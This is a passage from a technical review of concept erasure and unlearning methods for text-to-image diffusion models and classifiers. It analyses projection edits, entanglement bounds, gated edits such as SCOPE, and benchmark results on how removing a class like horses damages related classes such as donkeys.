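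All four scorers gave similar figures, so an error peculiar to one of them is unlikely, but they could share a bias. If a picture shows a wooden bench beside an ordinary bird, a scorer that confuses the two objects will report a wooden bird. That mistake would inflate the 35% measured before the edits more than the figures measured after them, because the bench is usually still in the picture before the edits. The true increase would then be larger than the reported one.

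## Must removing a class harm the classes that share its features?

STEREO stops prompts about jockeys from producing horses, but it also badly damages the model's ability to generate donkeys. ESD preserves that ability, but prompts about jockeys still produce horses. A better method might avoid both problems, or the conflict might be unavoidable.

Suppose again that two numbers describe each class, the first for what horses share with donkeys and the second for something donkeys lack. Horses lie along $f=(0.8,\,0.6)$ and donkeys along $r=(1,\,0)$, and both vectors have length 1. The obvious edit projects out the horse direction:

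$$x'=x-(x\cdot f)\,f$$

Horses become $(0,0)$. Donkeys have a dot product of 0.8 with $f$, so they become $(1,0)-0.8\,(0.8,\,0.6)=(0.36,\,-0.48)$. The squared length of this vector is 0.36, so donkeys keep 36% of their signal, and some of that is now in the second coordinate, which was zero for donkeys before the removal.

A gentler edit sets only the second number to zero. Donkeys don't change, but horses become $(0.8,\,0)$ and keep 64% of their squared length. The horse vector then points in the same direction as the donkey vector and is slightly shorter.

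It looks as if one class or the other has to give way, but a third edit spares donkeys and removes horses completely:

$$x'=x-\frac{x_2}{0.6}\,f$$

This edit subtracts the horse direction $f$ in proportion to the second number alone. A horse's second number is 0.6, so the edit subtracts $f$ once and nothing remains. A donkey's second number is 0, so the edit leaves it unchanged. This edit is an oblique projection, whereas the first was orthogonal.

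*LEACE* (2023), which introduced a method for erasing an attribute from a model's representations, has a similar example in which each data point is a pair of numbers. The first number is randomly +1 or −1, the attribute is also +1 or −1, and the second number is their sum. Setting the second number to zero hides the attribute and changes the data by an average squared distance of 2. Replacing the second number with a copy of the first hides the attribute equally well and changes the data by only 1. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) derives an oblique projection that removes the data's correlation with one attribute and exactly preserves its correlation with a chosen task.

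But someone has to choose what to preserve. Suppose the second number stands for riding gear, and the model also has a class for saddles at $(0,\,1)$.

| Edit | Horse (0.8, 0.6) | Donkey (1, 0) | Saddle (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project out the horse direction | (0, 0) | (0.36, −0.48) | (−0.48, 0.64) |
| Set the second number to zero | (0.8, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Oblique projection | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | (−1.33, 0) |

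The oblique projection turns the saddle vector into something like the donkey vector with its sign reversed. No linear edit can remove horses and spare both donkeys and saddles, because the horse vector is 0.8 times the donkey vector plus 0.6 times the saddle vector, and an edit that leaves both unchanged also leaves their weighted sum unchanged. A linear edit can therefore remove a class exactly without harming any of the preserved classes, as long as the forget class is not a linear combination of them.

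### Protecting a list of words

Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections*, apply this idea to the key and value matrices of a text-to-image model. They look for a change $\Delta W$ that gives exactly zero for every embedding on a list of words to preserve. For one word with embedding $e_f$ and a desired output $v^*$, their solution is

$$\Delta W=\frac{(v^*-W_0e_f)\,x^{\top}}{\|x\|^2}\,U^{\top},\qquad x=U^{\top}e_f$$

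Here $W_0$ is the old matrix, and the columns of $U$ are directions perpendicular to every listed word. The vector $x$ is the part of "horse" that no combination of listed words can produce. If donkeys are on the list and the desired output is zero, this is the oblique projection from the example.

Zhang and colleagues prove that their method keeps the outputs for words listed to be preserved exactly the same. UCE can't guarantee this, and Zhang and colleagues prove a lower bound on how much it changes the output for a listed word that overlaps with the target.

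The exact method fails when $x$ is zero, and a long list makes that more likely. Zhang and colleagues suggest keeping only the main directions of a long list, but the guarantee no longer covers the directions they drop. They also cite evidence that removing a concept mostly affects a small group of related ones, so a short list may be enough.

Close neighbours cause a different problem. If horses and donkeys had a cosine of 0.99, the second number for horses would be only 0.14, and the oblique edit would divide by it. The edit would still leave donkeys unharmed, but it would move saddles to about $(-7,\,0)$.

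Real prompts also vary around the listed embeddings. Lee, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Concept Pinpoint Eraser for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Residual Attention Gate*, calculate what that variation does. They assume that the word embeddings of each remaining concept $r$ scatter around an average $\mu_r$ equally in all directions, and find an expected squared change of

$$C\,\|\Delta W\|_F^2+\sum_r\pi_r\,\|\Delta W\mu_r\|_F^2$$

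where $\pi_r$ is the share of concept $r$, $C$ is the average amount of scatter, and $\|\Delta W\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries of the change. Zhang and colleagues' method can bring the second term to zero for listed concepts, but it doesn't touch the first term and may enlarge it. In the two-number example, the squared entries add up to 1 for the orthogonal projection and 2.78 for the oblique one.

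Lee and colleagues conclude that editing only these matrices may fail to preserve a wide range of concepts, and their analysis doesn't support a stronger claim. Prompts about donkeys probably vary more in setting and colour than in how horse-like they are, so the assumption of equal scatter could greatly exaggerate the harm. The analysis also gives only an upper limit on how much editing these matrices changes the layer's output, and the actual change could be small even when that limit is high.

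### Wang and colleagues' lower bound

Wang and colleagues aim for a result that covers every kind of edit, linear or not. Let $\Phi_\theta(p)$ be the activation that prompt $p$ produces at one chosen cross-attention layer and one denoising step, averaged over the positions in the picture. The activation region of a concept $c$ is the set of all such activations from prompts whose pictures contain it:

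$$\mathcal R_c=\{\Phi_\theta(p):\text{the picture drawn from }p\text{ contains }c\}$$

They thicken each region by a margin $\rho$, so that $\mathcal R_c^{(\rho)}$ contains every point within distance $\rho$ of it. The entanglement coefficient of the forget class $u$ is the share of its thickened region that other concepts also cover:

$$\kappa=\frac{\text{vol}\Big(\mathcal R_u^{(\rho)}\cap\bigcup_{c\neq u}\mathcal R_c^{(\rho)}\Big)}{\text{vol}\Big(\mathcal R_u^{(\rho)}\Big)}$$

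With $\kappa=0$ the horse region stands alone, and with $\kappa=1$ other concepts cover all of it.

Two more quantities describe the edited model, whose weights are $\hat\theta$. The first, $\varepsilon$, limits leakage, so no prompt of any kind may produce a horse with probability above $\varepsilon$. The second, $\gamma$, limits how far the edit moves the activations of other concepts on average. This average is the expected value of $\|\Phi_{\hat\theta}(p)-\Phi_\theta(p)\|$ when a concept other than horse is picked at random, followed by a prompt $p$ for that concept.

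Wang and colleagues make two assumptions. The smoothness assumption is that the chance of drawing a horse, $g(\theta,p)$, changes by at most $L$ per unit of movement in the activation, both between prompts and between the original and edited models. The minimum-movement assumption is that any edit that meets the leakage limit moves every activation in the horse region by at least a distance $\Delta>0$.

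The derivation is short. Take a prompt in the horse region. Before the edit it produces a horse with probability 1, and afterwards with probability at most $\varepsilon$. By smoothness,

$$1-\varepsilon\;\le\;g(\theta,p)-g(\hat\theta,p)\;\le\;L\,\|\Phi_{\hat\theta}(p)-\Phi_\theta(p)\|$$

so its activation must move by at least $(1-\varepsilon)/L$. Smoothness alone already gives this distance, so the minimum-movement assumption adds little. If a share $\kappa$ of the prompts for other concepts lies in the same region and has to move just as far, the average movement is at least $\kappa$ times that distance:

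$$\gamma\;\ge\;\frac{\kappa\,(1-\varepsilon)}{L}$$

Wang and colleagues estimate $L$ at about 0.174, so with $\varepsilon=0.05$, horse activations would have to move by at least 5.5 units. They estimate $\kappa$ for horses at 0.81, which means activations for the average non-horse prompt would have to move by at least 4.4 units. If $\kappa$ is above zero, $\varepsilon$ and $\gamma$ can't both be zero.

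### Does the proof work?

The weakest step is the use of $\kappa$, which is a share of the horse region, while the argument depends on the share of other concepts' prompts that fall inside that region. The two shares can differ enormously, just as most of a village's land can lie in a national park while the village takes up very little of the park.

In an appendix, Wang and colleagues state this step as a third assumption, that at least a share $\kappa$ of the other prompts falls in the overlap. They argue that it holds if prompts spread roughly evenly over their own concept's region. But an even spread would give the overlap as a share of the other concepts' regions, which is still the wrong fraction. Their vocabulary has 64 labels besides horse. They count seven of these as neighbours and describe overlap with the rest as negligible. Even if every prompt for the seven neighbours fell in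 the horse region, that would be 11% of the other prompts, far short of 81%, and the minimum average movement would drop from 4.4 to 0.6.

The regions can also overlap where there are no prompts. Suppose one horse activation lies at 0 on a line and one donkey activation at 1.5, with a margin of 1. The horse region then runs from −1 to 1 and the donkey region from 0.5 to 2.5, so they share a quarter of the horse region and $\kappa=0.25$. But neither prompt lies in the overlap, and an edit could move the horse activation without moving the donkey activation. The estimate of 0.81 avoids this problem because it counts actual horse prompts near neighbours' prompts, but it is still a share of horse prompts.

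A further problem is whether a donkey prompt near the horse region has to move at all. The proof extends the minimum distance from the horse region to the margin around it "by continuity". Continuity isn't enough, because the reason for moving a horse prompt is that it draws horses. If $h(p)$ is the chance that the original model draws a horse from prompt $p$, the smoothness assumption supports only

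$$\|\Phi_{\hat\theta}(p)-\Phi_\theta(p)\|\;\ge\;\frac{h(p)-\varepsilon}{L}$$

A prompt that always draws a horse must still move by $(1-\varepsilon)/L$. A prompt that draws a horse three times in ten needs to move much less, but a single picture of a horse would put it in the horse region, where the proof treats its probability of drawing a horse as 1. A donkey prompt that never draws a horse can stay where it is, because the right-hand side is zero or less.

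Under Wang and colleagues' smoothness assumption, two prompts with identical activations must have the same chance of producing a horse. If one prompt always produces a horse and another never does, their activations must be at least $1/L$ apart, or about 5.7 units with the estimated $L$. A prompt that shares its activation with one that always produces a horse must therefore produce horses too. Some of these prompts may carry another label, such as "mare", but an edit that removes horses ought to change their output.

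An edit also doesn't have to change the outputs of all prompts with the same activation at the chosen layer in the same way. The edited activation depends on the whole prompt and every earlier layer, and the model may distinguish horses from donkeys somewhere else. Among the same ten concepts in SDXL, Wang and colleagues found that pony overlapped completely with others in the text embeddings but not at all in the image network. In the older Stable Diffusion model, their estimate of castle's overlap ranged from 0 to 0.39 across six layers.

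Conversely, an edit may suppress horses without moving any activations at the chosen layer. For example, a filter that blanks out finished pictures containing horses could meet a strict leakage limit and leave every activation unchanged. The smoothness assumption rules out such edits, so the theorem covers fewer mechanisms than the word "any" implies. SEOT, which edits the text embedding, did something similar. It suppressed most requests for horses by name but caused no measurable movement at one of the layers that Wang and colleagues examined. However, it leaks too much to count as a counterexample to the theorem.

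Wang and colleagues tested smoothness only between different prompts in the unedited model, replacing "horse" with a synonym, a related animal or an unrelated object, or changing the scene, whereas the proof compares the same prompt before and after an edit. They report no violations, but they chose their limit, 0.174, to lie above all the measured points. They also found that six editing methods moved horse activations by about 6 to 16 units. This is consistent with the predicted minimum of 5.5, but it doesn't show that every successful edit must move them at least that far.

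Even a correct bound on movement would not bound the damage, because smoothness sets only an upper limit on how much a movement can change the picture. A large movement may change nothing: if an edit added the same constant to every activation and the next layer subtracted it, $\gamma$ would be large, but every donkey would look the same as before.

The closest thing to a quantitative test uses STEREO. Wang and colleagues measured how far it moved the activations of neighbours for five targets, then calculated $L$ by treating their inequality as an equality. The values fell between 0.0032 and 0.0035, and they take this consistency as a sign that STEREO operates at the bound. But they inferred $L$ from the same movements it is supposed to explain. A constant $L$ means that movement was roughly proportional to $\kappa$, and $L$ would be just as constant if STEREO always moved neighbours ten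 times as far as necessary.

The calculation also takes $\kappa$ from the middle of the network and movement from a later layer, but the theorem requires both to come from the same layer. With the values of $\kappa$ that Wang and colleagues report for the later layer, the formula gives 0.0015 for cats and 0.0050 for castles, so the consistency disappears. Wang and colleagues attribute the gap between these small values and the earlier 0.174 to differences between local and overall smoothness. However, the two estimates are also on different scales, because they come from different layers and only the earlier one averages over positions in the picture.

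The theorem therefore doesn't establish that removing horses must harm donkeys. Its prediction that classes will be harmed more the more they overlap with the removed class is still sensible, and experiments can test it without relying on the proof.

### A limit for edits that treat all inputs alike

In *SCOPE*, Cai, Kim and colleagues (2026) prove a narrower result about classifiers. They edit only the last set of features $z$, from which a final linear layer computes a score for each class. An edit passes their deletion test if a new linear classifier trained on the edited features can no longer tell the forgotten classes apart. They assume that each class forms a bell-shaped cloud of features, with the same shape for every class but a different centre. Under this assumption, a linear edit passes if and only if it erases all differences between the centres of the forgotten classes.

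They measure the harm to retain classes as the average squared change in those classes' scores, added up over the classes. If the retained inputs vary equally in all directions, the smallest possible harm is

$$\min\,\text{harm}=\|P_{\mathcal U}W_R^{\top}\|_F^2=\sum_i\cos^2\theta_i\;e_i$$

Here $\mathcal U$ is the set of directions that separate the forgotten classes, $P_{\mathcal U}$ is the projection onto it, and the rows of $W_R$ are the final layer's weights for the retain classes. The $\theta_i$ are the angles between $\mathcal U$ and the directions those weights respond to, and $e_i$ measures how strongly they respond to each one. Cai and colleagues call this minimum the entanglement frontier, and erasing exactly $\mathcal U$ attains it.

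The two-number example shows why no linear edit does better than the orthogonal projection. Suppose the model must forget two classes, say horses and zebras, whose centres differ along $f=(0.8,\,0.6)$, and the donkey score depends only on the first number. The edit has to erase $f$, which contributes 0.8 to the donkey score. The change in that score is a linear function of the input, $a\cdot z$, and must equal 0.8 when $z=f$. The shortest vector $a$ that satisfies this is $0.8f$, and its squared length is 0.64, which is the 64% that donkeys lost to the orthogonal projection.

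The oblique projection did not harm donkeys in the example, but here its harm is 1.78 because the retained inputs vary differently. In the example, every donkey had exactly zero as its second number, whereas Cai and colleagues assume in their formula that retained inputs vary as much along the second number as along the first. They also give a version for unequal variation. If the second number varied only a tenth as much as the first, the minimum harm would fall from 0.64 to about 0.017, and the oblique projection would come very close to it. Erasing shared directions therefore does a lot of harm when the retained inputs vary a lot along the directions that set the forgotten classes apart.

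Removing a class seems to harm the classes that share its features in real classifiers. Cai and colleagues tested objects, faces and speakers' voices, and found that the directions separating the forgotten classes lay almost entirely among those used to compute the retained classes' scores. The predicted harm closely matched the measured harm ($R^2$ between 0.93 and 1.00), even though real features don't vary equally in all directions. Erasing the same number of random directions did much less harm, so the overlap mattered more than the size of the edit.

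However, the frontier is uninformative when only one class is forgotten. One class has one centre, so there are no differences between centres to erase and the formula gives zero. For single classes, Cai and colleagues use a broader test of whether a new classifier can recognise the forgotten class among all the others.

### Acting only on the forget class

The proof depends on applying the same linear map to every input, and SCOPE, the method Cai and colleagues propose, avoids the limit by dropping that condition. It adds a gate $g$ between 0 and 1:

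$$z'=z-g(z)\,P_{\mathcal Q}\,z,\qquad g(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\tau m(z)}}$$

$P_{\mathcal Q}$ projects onto the directions to erase, which include those that separate the forgotten classes. The margin $m(z)$ is the highest forget-class score minus the highest retain-class score, both computed without the final layer's biases. The parameter $\tau$ sets how sharply the gate switches. With $\tau=1$, an input whose horse score leads by 4 points gets 98% of the projection, and one whose donkey score leads by 4 points gets 2%.

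A perfect gate would erase the forgotten classes and leave the rest unchanged. With an imperfect gate, the harm to the retained classes is at most a constant times the square root of the gate's average value on their inputs. If the forgotten class is horses, for example, the remaining harm falls mainly on donkeys that the classifier nearly mistakes for horses.

In a test with ten forgotten speakers, the gate protected the retained speakers. A newly trained classifier recognised them 92.4% of the time when the gate was on, compared with 80.9% after the same projection without a gate. It recognised the forgotten speakers 0% of the time in both cases. Erasing them depended on the choice of directions, because the classifier still recognised 89.4% of the forgotten recordings when the gate was on but random directions replaced the chosen ones.

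SCOPE blocks a class without removing it from the model. Cai and colleagues test the features after the gate, where the forgotten classes are very hard to recover. But the final layer and the network that computes the features stay frozen, so anyone with the weights can read the features before they reach the gate, where all the original information remains. The gate also needs the final layer's weights for horses to decide when to act.

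A comparison with retraining supports the same conclusion. Cai and colleagues retrained a face classifier without twenty people, and a new linear classifier trained on its features could still tell those people apart with 89.6% accuracy, because features learned from other faces also work on theirs. After unlearning with SCOPE, a new linear classifier did no better than chance. Since a model that had never learned the twenty faces would still produce features that distinguish them, SCOPE has to recognise those faces in order to suppress the features. *Suppression or Deletion* (2026) finds that most approximate unlearning methods leave recoverable information in intermediate layers, so SCOPE is not unusual in this respect.

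Removing every trace of a class has limits, even with nonlinear edits. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) studies how much other information a representation can keep when all information about a concept is removed. Its method can guarantee perfect erasure only if the representations take a finite number of values with a known distribution, and that distribution is difficult to estimate from a small sample.

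### Gates in image generators

SCOPE's gate takes a finished image as input, so a generator needs a different kind of gate, one that acts before the image exists. Lee and colleagues place theirs in the cross-attention layers, where it operates on the prompt. They prove that a gate equal to 1 for the target and 0 for everything else would leave other concepts' keys and values unchanged, but they say finding such a gate is infeasible. For example, it would have to act on "Bill Clinton" but not on "Bill Murray", even though both contain "Bill". They instead train an approximate gate that uses the relationships between words in a prompt.

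Training the gate brings back a version of the original conflict. Lee and colleagues warn that a selective gate trained on a limited number of examples may miss other ways of asking for the target. They therefore alternate between searching for altered embeddings that get past the gate and retraining it to catch them, and they use a separate loss to keep it from activating on similar concepts. A gate that catches more disguised requests for horses is likely to act on more donkeys by mistake. But these mistakes come from failing to tell the two apart, so a better detector can reduce them even if horses and donkeys share most of their features.

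Other gates depend on the image as it is generated. *Localized Concept Erasure for Text to Image Diffusion Models* (2025) uses a gate designed to act only on image embeddings of the target. *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* first runs the network to find which parts of the image respond to words associated with the target. It then runs the network again and weakens the influence of those words in each part, in proportion to how strongly that part responded. This could remove a horse from an image but keep a donkey beside it, provided the donkey's part of the image doesn't respond to the word "horse".

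Like SCOPE's gates, these are easy to remove for anyone who has the weights. A developer can merge a linear edit into the original matrix, so the released model no longer contains the old values. Lee and colleagues' gate protects donkeys because it is nonlinear, but the nonlinearity also prevents merging. The original matrix stays in the model, and the gated correction is added to its output.

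## How much do related classes lose in practice, and is sharing the cause?

The proofs don't establish how much worse a model gets at generating donkeys when an edit removes horses, so researchers have to measure it. Wang and colleagues, whose theorem predicts more damage where classes overlap more, measured this kind of damage for thirteen unlearning methods.

### Thirteen methods, five targets

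They edited Stable Diffusion v1.4 to remove dogs, bears, horses, cats or castles, one at a time. For each target they generated about 200 pictures per kind of prompt, though the exact counts run from 100 for direct requests to 500 for related concepts. CLIP then gave every picture one of 65 labels. The erasure score is unlearning accuracy on the direct requests, in percent. The neighbour score compares accuracy before and after the edit:

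$$\text{NP}=\frac{100}{|N|}\sum_{c\in N}\frac{\text{accuracy on }c\text{ after the edit}}{\text{accuracy on }c\text{ before the edit}}$$

$N$ contains the five to seven related concepts whose activations are closest to the target's. A score of 100 means no loss. The control score is the same ratio for three unrelated concepts, such as cactus, jellyfish and melon.

| Method | Erasure | Neighbours | Controls |
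|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 80.6 | 88.6 | 99.3 |
| SEOT | 82.6 | 85.1 | 98.7 |
| ESD | 80.7 | 80.6 | 97.0 |
| TRUST | 94.2 | 76.4 | 98.0 |
| EraseDiff | 79.4 | 73.4 | 95.8 |
| Concept Pinpoint Eraser | 99.6 | 71.9 | 99.6 |
| AdvUnlearn | 98.5 | 71.5 | 99.4 |
| SAFREE | 91.4 | 64.7 | 85.7 |
| SAeUron (four targets) | 78.4 | 59.0 | 89.2 |
| SLD | 99.6 | 58.8 | 89.1 |
| SalUn | 93.7 | 58.4 | 90.2 |
| RECE | 99.4 | 56.1 | 93.5 |
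| STEREO | 99.8 | 18.0 | 70.8 |

EraseDiff, a 2024 fine-tuning method, balances a forgetting objective against a retaining one. No method averaged both above 90 on erasure and above 80 on neighbours across the targets, though TRUST came closest. UCE kept the most of the neighbours, and did so with an empty list of words to preserve. But its results varied widely between targets, with a standard deviation of 18 points for erasure and 25 for neighbours. STEREO's overall erasure score is slightly too high, since its scores for the five targets average 98.5, but the error hardly matters given its neighbour score of 18.

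The damage is mostly confined to related classes. Twelve of the methods kept more than 85% of their accuracy on unrelated control objects. STEREO is again the exception, mainly because it kept only 27% of that accuracy after removing horses.

### When the neighbour is a kind of dog

The neighbour score is flawed because some neighbours are concepts that the edit should remove. Wang and colleagues chose neighbours by distance between activations, and the concepts closest to "dog" were puppies and breeds of dog. The next table adds the score of a perfect edit, meaning one that removes everything the class name covers and harms nothing else.

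| Removed class | Neighbours scored | Perfect edit | STEREO | AdvUnlearn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | puppy, labrador, husky, beagle, retriever | 0 | 1.8 | 63.1 |
| Bear | grizzly, panda, polar bear, cub, koala | 20 | 13.8 | 67.4 |
| Horse | pony, mare, stallion, foal, donkey, zebra, mule | 43 | 14.7 | 71.4 |
| Cat | kitten, lynx, leopard, tiger, cheetah | 80 | 27.6 | 72.4 |
| Castle | fortress, palace, citadel, keep, manor, cathedral | 100 | 32.0 | 83.1 |

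A perfect edit would average about 49, so it could never reach 80. Even the 100 in the last row is slightly too high, because a keep is the main tower of a castle. A high score can also mean that the edit failed. ESD kept 93.5% of the accuracy on dog's neighbours, which Wang and colleagues count as good preservation, but a model that still draws beagles and huskies has not forgotten dogs.

The erasure score has the opposite fault. If a request for a dog produces a labrador and CLIP labels it "labrador", the request counts as successfully erased. Wang and colleagues found that their classifier recognised 97% of the target pictures, but they only tested whether it could tell the five targets apart, which is much easier than telling a mare from a stallion. Before any edit, CLIP gave the intended label to 54–86% of the neighbour and control pictures, depending on the target.

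STEREO still does real damage to related classes. Only the keep, among castle's neighbours, is part of a castle, yet STEREO lost two thirds of the neighbours. Its score of 1.8 for dogs suggests that it removes nearly every member of a class. If so, its remaining score for horses must come from donkeys, zebras and mules, of which it kept about a third. The same calculation gives about a third for the wild cats.

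Castle comes closest here to a fair test of separate classes, and two methods passed it. SEOT scored 98.0 on erasure and 98.2 on neighbours, and AdvUnlearn scored 100 and 83.1. Wang and colleagues offer a different explanation, that castles overlap less with other concepts than animals do.

### Benchmarks that keep the classes apart

*EMMA* (Wei, Nakashima and Garcia, 2025) largely avoids the problem of nested classes. Its 79 targets are the everyday objects in COCO, a standard collection of labelled photographs, where bicycles and motorbikes, for example, are separate categories and neither contains the other. For each target, the paper uses the five objects ChatGPT listed as most similar and fifteen drawn at random.

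The unedited model drew the right object about 94% of the time, both for objects similar to the removed one and for random objects. After UCE edits, accuracy was 86.0% on similar objects and 93.4% on random ones. For MACE, which also changes the cross-attention weights, the figures were 79.4% and 91.6%, and for ESD they were 74.6% and 87.8%. The loss on similar objects was between three and nine times the loss on random ones. For example, after bicycles were removed, the edited models were worse at drawing motorbikes.

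MACE also suppressed 98.6% of direct requests and kept 84% of the unedited model's accuracy on similar objects, so on this benchmark one method did pass 90% on erasure and 80% on neighbours. Wang and colleagues did not test MACE. The two results are compatible, since some household objects have no close relative among the 79, but MACE's result makes the failure of thirteen methods look less like a general rule.

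*Erasing More Than Intended?* (Amara, Humayun and colleagues, 2025) tests closely related concepts. Its benchmark, EraseBench, has more than a hundred concepts, including tigers and cheetahs as tests for the removal of cats. Accuracy on such lookalikes fell from 85.0% before editing to between 64% and 83% after, with UCE again losing least. For pairs such as goldfish and guppy, accuracy fell from 92.1% to as little as 36.7%. The largest drop was with Receler (2024), which trains small add-on networks against prompts designed to bring the class back.

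Saha and colleagues report the largest losses overall. In their SEE benchmark, accuracy on everything the model should have kept fell from about 92% to between 53% and 67%. Concepts whose text embeddings were closer to the target's lost more. Removing "cup" lowered accuracy on "wine glass" from 91% to between 41% and 48%, depending on the method.

The table compares the four methods that appear in at least three of these tests. Each figure is the percentage of the unedited model's accuracy that remained after editing.

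| Method | Wang's neighbours | EMMA, similar objects | EraseBench, lookalikes | SEE, everything retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 89 | 91 | 97 | 73 |
| MACE | – | 84 | 78 | 60 |
| ESD | 81 | 79 | 78 | 58 |
| AdvUnlearn | 72 | – | 76 | 60 |

The first three columns are surprisingly similar, given that the researchers chose different targets and neighbours. A related class typically loses between a tenth and a quarter of its accuracy after an edit.

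The losses in SEE are larger than in the other columns, though they should be smaller because most of the concepts it averages over are unrelated to the target. UCE kept 99% of its accuracy on unrelated concepts in both of the other tests that measured it. The reason may be SEE's prompts. Saha and colleagues also remove combinations such as "blue couch", and many of the prompts for retained objects contain the word "blue", so an edit that weakens a colour would affect results across the benchmark. The losses were almost the same on two later versions of Stable Diffusion, so they are not specific to one model.

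Accuracy also misses some of the damage, because a tiger with a misplaced leg is still recognisable as a tiger. Amara and colleagues showed eleven people pairs of pictures of concepts that the edit should have left alone, one from the original model and one from a model edited with UCE. People mostly preferred the original for overall quality and for having fewer distortions. An automatic measure of visual flaws, on which higher is better, fell from 88 to 72 for concepts related to cats after a UCE edit. The scores were 74 with MACE and 75 with AdvUnlearn, so UCE's advantage in accuracy disappears on this measure.

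Two other benchmarks so far provide little evidence about object classes. *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark* (2024) covers 33 concepts across celebrities, styles, protected works and explicit content, and no method was best on all of its criteria. *eval-unlearn* (Mansi, Raghavan and colleagues, 2026) provides software that runs twelve methods under the same conditions and measures retention, among other things, but its public leaderboard compares how well methods remove nudity.

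### Does overlap predict the loss?

Similar classes lose more than unrelated ones, as one would expect if they share features with the target. But their names also have similar text embeddings and appear in the same kinds of captions. Similar classes are also easier to confuse. A classifier may mistake a slightly deformed motorbike for a bicycle but is unlikely to mistake it for a banana, so the same drop in image quality lowers accuracy more among similar classes.

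EraseBench includes pairs of concepts linked by a set phrase, such as "sun and moon", and tests what happens to one when an edit removes the other. ESD, MACE and AdvUnlearn kept 73% to 80% of their accuracy on these partners, compared with 76% to 78% on lookalikes. For these methods, a habitual link between words seems to do about as much harm as a visual resemblance. Some of the partners also look alike (the sun and the moon are both bright discs), so the test only partly separates language from looks, but it gives some reason to doubt that shared visual features are the whole cause.

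Wang and colleagues measure sharing more directly with an entanglement coefficient $\kappa$, the share of a target's activations that lie near a neighbour's. They estimate it at 0.27 for castle, 0.77 for cat, 0.81 for horse, 0.82 for bear and 0.89 for dog. Donkeys alone cover 41% of the horse activations, zebras 30% and mules 22%, compared with 78% for mares. Each of castle's neighbours covers between 5% and 12%.

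For STEREO, the neighbour score falls at every step as $\kappa$ rises, from 32.0 for castle to 1.8 for dog. With five targets, a perfect ordering in the predicted direction would arise by chance 1 time in 120. AdvUnlearn's scores also fall at every step, as do SAeUron's over the four targets it covers. The pattern is weaker or absent in the other methods with scores for each target. The rank correlation between $\kappa$ and the score, which is −1 for a perfect falling order, is −0.5 for SalUn and SEOT, −0.3 for EraseDiff and +0.1 for ESD.

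The score of a perfect edit also falls at every step as $\kappa$ rises, from 100 for castle to 0 for dog. Puppies produce activations close to those of dogs because they are dogs, so a target whose neighbours are mostly members of its own class will get a high $\kappa$. We therefore can't tell from these five targets whether neighbours are lost because they share features with the target or because they belong to it. For STEREO, the second explanation fits the results fairly well. If it removed every member of the class, then it kept about a third of the neighbours outside the class for castle, cat and horse alike, even though $\kappa$ rises from 0.27 to 0.81.

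Wang and colleagues added five targets to fill the gap between castle and the animals: snake ($\kappa$ = 0.37), fish (0.52), tree (0.63), butterfly (0.66) and car (0.83). Averaged over four methods, the neighbour score again falls with each increase in $\kappa$, but only from 65.0 to 58.8, while $\kappa$ more than doubles. Within single methods, the correlations between $\kappa$ and the neighbour score range from −0.2 to −0.7. With five targets, a correlation of −0.7 or lower would arise by chance about one time in nine, and Wang and colleagues call these figures descriptive.

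Nearly all the new neighbours are members of the class, such as cobras for snake, salmon for fish and oaks for tree. The scores therefore measure how far an edit aimed at a general word also affects the specific names under it, which is closer to a test of leakage than of collateral damage. ESD met the 90 and 80 thresholds on snakes because it blocked the word "snake" but still drew cobras.

Across all ten targets, the rank correlation is −0.81 for STEREO, −0.53 for SalUn, −0.33 for EraseDiff and −0.15 for ESD. With only ten targets, chance could easily produce any of these except STEREO's. The edits also differed in strength, which makes the comparison harder to interpret. For example, EraseDiff suppressed only 32% of requests for trees but 92% for fish.

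On SDXL, Wang and colleagues tested three targets with ESD. Cat ($\kappa=0.65$) scored 90.9, castle (0.72) scored 85.0 and dog (0.92) scored 77.1. The order fits the prediction, and stronger erasure can't explain it, because ESD suppressed dog the least. But three targets would fall into this order by chance one time in six. $\kappa$ also depends heavily on where it is measured. Castle's was 0.72 on SDXL but 0.27 on the older Stable Diffusion v1.4, and even on v1.4 it was 0.77 when they recorded activations at the tenth of fifty denoising steps.

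FLUX, a newer model, processes text and image together and has no cross-attention layer of the kind they used. A substitute estimate of $\kappa$ was near 1 for everything, including airplanes and teapots, so it was useless. They could still measure the damage, which was severe. After ESD edits, the neighbours of dog scored 35.6, those of cat 37.8 and those of castle 40.5, while controls scored above 95. Neighbours can evidently lose a lot even when, as in FLUX, their text embeddings don't measurably overlap with the target's. However, ESD ran with different settings on each model, and FLUX's score for dogs may be lower partly because the edit reached the breeds as well.

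Another comparison is evidence against a simple link between overlap and loss. Wang and colleagues found that STEREO moved the activations of cat's neighbours three times as far as those of castle's neighbours. Yet the damage was nearly the same, with neighbour scores of 27.6 for cat and 32.0 for castle.

### Training models that share less

Correlations across targets can't show whether sharing is the cause, because targets such as dogs and castles also differ in many other ways. A better experiment would keep the target and the unlearning method fixed and change only how much the model shares features between classes. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) did something close to this with language models in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*. The class to be forgotten was biology, and they measured how well the model predicted text rather than image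 quality.

They trained six small models, with 254 million parameters each, on English Wikipedia. Biology articles made up about 3.7% of the text. In each of a model's sixteen layers, they set aside a small group of weights for biology, consisting of one attention head out of 32 and 64 of the 4,096 hidden units. A technique called selective gradient masking then controlled which weights learned from which articles:

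| Articles | Change to training | Weights that learn |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | Discard the gradients of all weights outside the biology group | Biology group only |
| A random 10% of the others | Switch the biology group off | All the other weights |
| The remaining 90% | None | All weights |

Of the six models, one was trained without masking, one with masking throughout, and the other four with masking for the last 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of training. The technique's inventors intended developers to delete the biology group after training, which would remove biology from the model. Wybitul and colleagues left the group in place because they wanted models that knew biology but kept it more separate.

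To check that this had worked, they averaged the final-layer activations over each article and compared how these averages were distributed for different subjects. Biology moved further from the other subjects, by three measures of distance, as the share of masked training grew. Most of the change came between 40% and 60%, so the six models are more like two groups than an evenly spaced series.

They then made every model unlearn biology in three ways. Weighted gradient ascent (WGA) raises the error on biology while lowering it on other text. Weight divergence regularization (WDR) uses no biology text at all, and trains on the rest while pushing the weights away from their starting values $\theta^0$:

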